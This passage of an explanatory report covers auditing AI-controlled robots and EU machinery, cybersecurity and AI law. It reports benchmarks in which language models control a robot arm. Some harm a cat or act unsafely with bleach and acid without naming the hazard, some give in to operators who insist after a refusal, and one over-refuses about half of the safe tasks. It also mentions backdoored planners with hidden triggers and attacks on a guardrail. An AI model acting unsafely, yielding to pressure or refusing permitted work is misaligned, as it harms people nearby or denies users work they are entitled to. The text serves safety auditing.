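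When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models identified more than 87% of the hazardous ones. When the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra rated closing a microwave door near a cat as risky, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat and then hit the cat while closing the door. Episodes with a risk of poisoning, such as medicine left within a child's reach, ended in harm 61.1% of the time. In about half of all harmful episodes, the model's written explanation did not mention the hazard or the victim.

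The team also tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refused and did little harm only because they could rarely complete a task. When the team trained three of the models on harmless demonstrations, those three completed more safe scenes and caused more harm in hazardous ones. An auditor who sees a low rate of harm should therefore check how many safe tasks the robot completed. A robot that completes most tasks may still be unsafe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites another benchmark in which models with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes.

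*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, in formats ranging from a chat question to control of a simulated arm. The instructions never mentioned the hazard, which the model had to find in a label, a stored record, the layout of the room or its own earlier actions. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. In a task that involved mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases toxic gas, unsafe actions rose from 4 to 19 out of 60.

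The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every format, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. Replacing a commercial model with an open-weight one to save money may therefore greatly change a robot's safety, even if both models give good answers in chat.

Models can also be too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored whether a model chose the right type of response, identified the danger and proposed a workable action. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences. It never agreed outright to a prohibited task, but it refused, asked a question or added conditions for 49.2% of the images where it should simply have gone ahead.

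### A cup of bleach within the speed limit

If the safety controller keeps the arm within its speed and force limits whatever command the model sends, a robot maker might argue that none of these errors matter because the worst outcome is a light bump. This is a good argument for collisions, provided that the limits suit the site and the model can't change them.

But suppose the arm carries a cup of bleach to the breakfast table at 250 mm/s. It breaks no limit, and its slow, steady movement makes a spill less likely. The safety controller receives speeds, positions and forces, which would be almost identical if the cup held water. Chang and colleagues sort household hazards into fire, heat contact, collision, electrical hazards, poisoning and property damage. Speed and force limits directly address only collisions, and if the model mistakenly has the arm pick up a knife, the arm could still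 cut someone without exceeding the force limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) similarly distinguishes low-level collision-avoidance systems from "semantic" safety, which covers common-sense limits on what a robot should do around people.

The maker's argument is stronger when the robot can't reach anything dangerous. If a planner in the UR20 cell chooses between smooth plastic parts, a wrong choice spoils a product. A kitchen with 30 objects has 435 possible pairs, and a few of them, such as bleach and an acidic descaler, are dangerous together. The auditor should list the objects the robot can reach and ask, for each one, which protections would still work if the model were wrong about it. A locked cupboard would still work, as would a position limit in the safety controller that keeps the arm away from the cleaning products, because neither requires software to recognise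 bleach.

### How many trials are enough

When hazardous objects have to stay within reach, the auditor has to test the model's behaviour. Before the first trial, the auditor records and freezes the versions of the model and its add-ons, the maker's standing instructions to the model, the guardrail's rules and the randomness setting, because these can change the result. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time, and more randomness raised this to 25.7%. With the reasoning in place, the rate was 4.3% at both randomness settings.

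If the robot passes every one of n independent trials, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a robot has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a robot that handles 20 requests a day like those tested would fail about once every five days. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the robot fails three times in 300 trials, the report should give the confidence interval, about 0.2% to 2.9%, along with the observed 1%.

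The formula requires independent trials, but repeats of one task are not independent. Alt ran each task ten times with the objects in the same places, so the runs differed only in the model's random choices. He therefore calculated his intervals from differences between tasks, which gave a range of 22 to 43 percentage points for the 33-point increase from chat to simulator. If an auditor runs ten tasks 30 times each and every repeat of a task ends the same way, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. It is better to vary the wording, objects, lighting and people present, and to repeat a smaller number of scenes exactly to see how often the outcome changes.

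The trials should include harmless versions of each task, such as one with a cup of water in place of the bleach, to reveal needless refusals. They should also include an operator who insists after a refusal, because Alt found that models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. Most of these trials can run in simulation, and the physical ones can safely use coloured water in a bottle labelled as bleach. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a tool for such tests. Its developers used it to measure how often six models refused four unsafe instructions on a real two-armed robot.

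Auditors can't use ordinary trials, however many they run, to put an upper limit on how often deliberate attacks would succeed. The altered Binghamton planners would probably pass a test of 300 normal instructions, because none of the instructions would contain a trigger. The audit report should give the results for ordinary use and for attacks separately.

The auditor has to repeat the tests after every update to the model, its add-ons or the guardrail. If the old version failed in none of 300 trials and the new one fails in three, the difference could be chance, so both versions need more trials. A cloud-based model can change overnight, but 300 physical trials at two minutes each take ten hours, so the owner needs a way to keep the robot on the old version until the retest is finished. The auditor should also withhold some test scenes from the maker, who might otherwise train the model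 on them.

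## What European law requires a robot maker to show

Few owners can run 300 trials after every model update, so they depend largely on the maker's evidence. European law determines what evidence the maker must produce, how long the maker must keep it and whether anyone else has to check it.

Suppose a company wants to sell a warehouse robot in the European Union. The robot is a wheeled platform with an arm that moves boxes between shelves. A camera feeds a machine-learning model that detects people, and a detection triggers the protective stop. In December 2026, the maker has to plan for these dates:

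| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Some older guides wrongly give its start date as 14 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU miscalculated the dates and corrected them within a week of publication. Later amendments added emergency procedures and revised the treatment of AI, but did not change the start date.

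Which law applies depends on when the maker first supplies each individual robot. A robot first supplied in February has to meet the Regulation, even if an identical one supplied on 19 January fell under the old Directive.

The Regulation excludes most household appliances, ordinary road vehicles, and machines specially designed for military or police use, so robot vacuums and driverless cars come under other laws. A maker may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a visible sign marks it as non-compliant, but the maker must protect people during demonstrations.

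### Protection against tampering

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9 covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate changes to the software, data or hardware that keep the robot safe. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify and adequately protect the software and data that are critical for compliance, which here would include the detector's model file. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running at any time and collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, including legitimate ones.

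Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Neither the operator nor the robot may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard either.

The Regulation doesn't define "adequately" or "reasonably foreseeable", but published cases help to clarify them. After the advisories on the Vision 60, a maker could hardly argue that a stranger impersonating the operator's tablet was unforeseeable. But it might reasonably argue that a small warehouse robot need not withstand an attack by a state with unlimited time and money.

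An auditor can also apply some of Annex III's rules directly. If a robot has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. The user must be able to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment needed and, where appropriate, a description of the test. An owner who can't find out how to test the person detector should ask the maker for the description and any special equipment.

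### Five years of changes and one year of decisions

The control system must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. If the robot has "self-evolving" behaviour, it must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the decision data must be, and more detail can require far more storage. Suppose the detector makes 20 decisions a second for 16 hours a day. At 200 bytes per decision, a year's records take up about 84 gigabytes. Storing a 100-kilobyte image with each decision would raise that to about 42 terabytes. Without images, the records would show that the detector detected nobody, but not whether somebody was there. A reasonable compromise might be to keep images only from just before a stop, a collision or an uncertain detection.

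These records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision gives an owner investigating an accident no right to them, so the owner should secure access in the purchase contract. The same applies to source code in the technical file, which authorities can request if they need it to check compliance.

### Who assesses the person detector

For most machines, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Some products need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to assess them, and the mark then carries that body's number. For the warehouse robot, the assessment route depends on whether the detector is self-evolving and whether it is sold separately.

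| Person detector | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving, built into the robot | A notified body assesses the detector, and the maker assesses the rest of the robot |
| Self-evolving, sold separately | A notified body assesses it for the supplier |
| Not self-evolving, sold separately | The supplier, if it applies listed standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
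| Not self-evolving, built into the robot | Probably the maker, as part of the whole robot |

The last row is an inference. The Regulation's list of products that need special procedures includes devices that detect people, but a detector that the maker builds into a robot and never sells separately doesn't seem to be a product of its own.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) points out that most models don't keep learning, because their makers fix the parameters after training and before use. It nevertheless reads the term as referring to what a system can do, not just when it learns, and concludes that a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts its behaviour during operation.

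This reading would give testing companies more work, and it doesn't settle what counts as adapting. A fixed detector responds differently to different images, but so does an ordinary light sensor. But a fixed model can miss people just as dangerously as one that keeps learning, so a narrow reading would exempt many detectors for a reason that has little to do with risk.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that might settle the question, though it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions in October 2026, and its explanation of autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The Commission's expert group approved the chapter on corruption on 5 November, and that chapter is available. A maker with a fixed detector should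 record why it believes self-assessment is allowed, and an auditor should check that reasoning before relying on the CE mark.

Even when a notified body is involved, it might not examine the whole stopping function. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirms that only the embedded learning system needs outside assessment. Suppose the assessor finds that the detector reliably recognises people 4 metres away. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 3 metres to stop. If a heavier load halves the deceleration, the robot needs 5 metres and hits the person, even though the detector worked as certified. Only the maker assesses whether the detection range is long enough for the robot to stop, so an auditor should test the detector and brakes together.

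Assessors need to understand both machinery and machine learning. Under the notified bodies' guidance, they should check a detector against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but they don't need to be fully authorised under that Act. The bodies wrote that guidance before the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, so a maker should ask which criteria its assessor will use.

A shortage of qualified assessors is plausible because new cybersecurity duties could add to their work at the same time. As a hypothetical example, if a body can complete 10 assessments a year and receives 25 applications, the last applicant waits two and a half years. The number of bodies that can assess learning systems will matter more than the number that can assess machinery in general.

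A maker that applies early may lose a little of the time it can use the certificate. A certificate lasts at most five years from the day of issue, but the maker can't use it before 20 January 2027. One issued on 20 October 2026 therefore gives at most four years and nine months of use.

### What a harmonised standard gives the maker

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard under that law, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker can choose another solution, but then has to show that it meets those requirements.

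The Official Journal listed both parts of the 2025 robot standard, ISO 10218, under the old Directive on 7 September 2026. That listing gives makers a presumption of conformity for only four and a half months, until the Regulation replaces the Directive. IBF Solutions mentions no listing under the Regulation in its account, updated on 18 September, and the annex that ISO's European counterpart added to Part 1 matches its clauses only to the Directive.

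A standard's existing listing does not carry over automatically to the Regulation. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were comparing about 670 existing standards with the Regulation. The Commission will list standards with restrictions where they leave gaps on AI, cybersecurity or autonomous behaviour, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary by the construction equipment industry association CECE. The Commission expected to list the first batch in the third quarter of 2026. A maker that wants to rely on ISO 10218 after 20 January therefore has to check whether it is listed under the Regulation and read any restrictions. Without a listing, following the standard is still good technical evidence but creates no presumption of conformity.

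Part 1 doesn't cover the movement of the warehouse robot's platform, so even with a full listing, the maker would need other evidence that the platform won't run someone over or tip when the arm reaches out.

A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to cover protection against corruption. In April, the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026 and have it listed before January. IBF Solutions' page of 11 November still uses its draft name. If the standard is listed late, a supplier that sells a person detector separately may need a notified body, because no listed standard covers the cybersecurity requirements. The maker of a complete robot containing that detector can still do its own assessment, provided the robot isn't on the special list.

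The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. To limit their liability, they should also consider the state of science and technology. For a learned detector, that would include published evidence of how such models fail.

### Reporting attacks and supplying updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with software or other digital elements that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw has had to report it to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

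1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

If the warehouse robot's maker finds evidence of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The maker must also inform affected users. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

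A flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who tests their own robot doesn't trigger the duty to report, so the Shark vacuum flaw might not have been reportable, even though hundreds of thousands of vacuums appeared vulnerable. A maker can only report attacks it notices, so an auditor should ask who checks its logs at weekends.

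From 11 December 2027, makers must deliver products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must assess cybersecurity risks, list the software components, run a process for handling reported flaws, and keep technical documentation. They must also provide security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. The period must reflect how long customers can reasonably expect to use the product, so five years would be hard to justify for a warehouse robot that its maker advertises as lasting twelve. Makers must also show buyers when support ends.

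The duties also cover cloud services that the maker designed and the robot can't work without, so the assessment includes the servers that command a fleet. Most products, probably including this robot, won't need an outside cybersecurity assessor.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act would originally have applied its rules for high-risk systems directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

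The Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, makers can rely on those listed under the AI Act.

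For about 18 months after January 2027, the warehouse robot may therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which don't set detailed rules for training data. A maker could use a detector trained mostly on images of people standing upright. The general duty to assess risks would still require the maker to consider a worker crouching beside a shelf, but no clause would set how many images of crouching people the training data must include.

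The meaning of "self-evolving" could matter again in 2028. Under the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product concerned also requires third-party assessment. If a fixed, built-in detector doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the new AI requirements may not apply to it either. The Commission could prevent this by clarifying "self-evolving" or changing the list of products.

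The software that plans the robot's tasks is even less likely to get an outside assessment, because the Machinery Regulation's list covers learning systems only if they ensure safety functions. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that only chooses which box to move may not qualify for this exclusion, because it could endanger people by choosing a leaking container of acid. The maker should explain in writing whether the exclusion applies to its planner.

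### Evidence that serves several laws

The maker can sign one EU declaration of conformity that names every applicable law requiring one. It can also reuse much of the evidence:

| Evidence | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI requirements by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment that includes attacks | Hazards to people | Cybersecurity risks | Risks from the AI system |
| Software and model inventory | Identifies safety software | Lists components that may have flaws | Documents the AI system |
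| Protected logs | Changes and safety decisions | Security events | Operation of the AI system |
| Detector tests in the warehouse | Whether the stop protects people | Little direct use | Accuracy and robustness |
| Update and incident records | Versions of safety software | Fixes and reports of attacks | Performance after sale |

The same document still has to cover different requirements. A penetration test may show that strangers can't reach the detector's settings, which helps with the first two laws, but it doesn't measure how often the detector misses a person in a dark aisle. A maker could keep one file per robot version and mark which requirement each test supports, which would also help an auditor notice when a certificate refers to an older version.

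### Existing robots and later changes

A robot that complied with the old Directive when its maker first supplied it can still be used and resold after January. The Regulation doesn't require its owner to add tamper protection or a five-year log. Employers still have duties under workplace safety law, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also covers older products. The Act's other duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them.

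Old certificates remain valid until they expire, but newly sold robots must meet the new requirements. The European Commission says a maker can get a supplementary certificate limited to cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, except private individuals who change a machine for their own use. A change is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong, or new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system.

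Suppose the warehouse owner installs another company's detection model, which recognises people at 3 metres instead of 4. This increases the risk, but the change might not count as a substantial modification if the owner could restore safety by lowering the robot's speed. If the original maker sends the same model as a planned update, it isn't a substantial modification, although the maker remains responsible for keeping the robot compliant. The legal category therefore doesn't determine whether the stop needs a retest.

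The Cyber Resilience Act has its own definition of a substantial modification, which depends on whether a change affects cybersecurity compliance or the product's intended purpose. An update could be substantial under one law and not the other, so the maker needs to record a decision under each.

### Industry's objections and the replies

The Commission received many requests, in position papers, to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements and align them with the Cyber Resilience Act. Without a delay, makers have to meet the Regulation's requirements in January 2027 and the Act's broader ones that December. The Commission replied in April that it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to the supporting standards. When a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", the Commission only took note of the suggestion.

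The complaint about missing standards is stronger than the one about overlap, because makers can reuse evidence where requirements overlap but can't follow an unpublished standard. Still, a delay would have let makers sell robots for almost another year without a specific duty to protect their safety software from intruders. The cases of the UR20 and the Unitree robots suggest that this protection is needed before the standards are ready.

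Industry got much of what it wanted on AI. The Omnibus acknowledges that delays in standards and assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the two laws might overlap for machinery. The EU responded by simplifying the compliance route while promising a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether it delivers that protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to add.

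An outside assessment costs a small maker more per robot than a large one. For example, if the assessment costs 60,000 euros, it adds 30 euros to the price of each robot for a maker that sells 2,000 and 3,000 euros for one that sells 20. The Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to consider the needs of smaller companies when they set fees, but does not cap them. A small maker might do better to buy a detector that its supplier has already had certified, then spend its own money on testing the stop function as a whole.

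### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent general requirement that a maker assess a warehouse robot before selling it. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and instead applies general workplace rules, such as those on lockout, mainly to employers. Makers usually follow voluntary standards, including the American version of ISO 10218, because customers ask for them and because ignoring them could weaken a maker's position in court. Without a required assessment, new designs can reach warehouses sooner, but public authorities may not examine a robot until it has injured someone, as in the Ajin case.

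China has a standard for the information security of service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. The T marks it as recommended, so a maker must follow it only if a law, a contract or its own public commitment requires it. A Chinese maker that exports the warehouse robot to Europe could include test results under this standard in its technical file, but they would not create a presumption that the robot meets European law.
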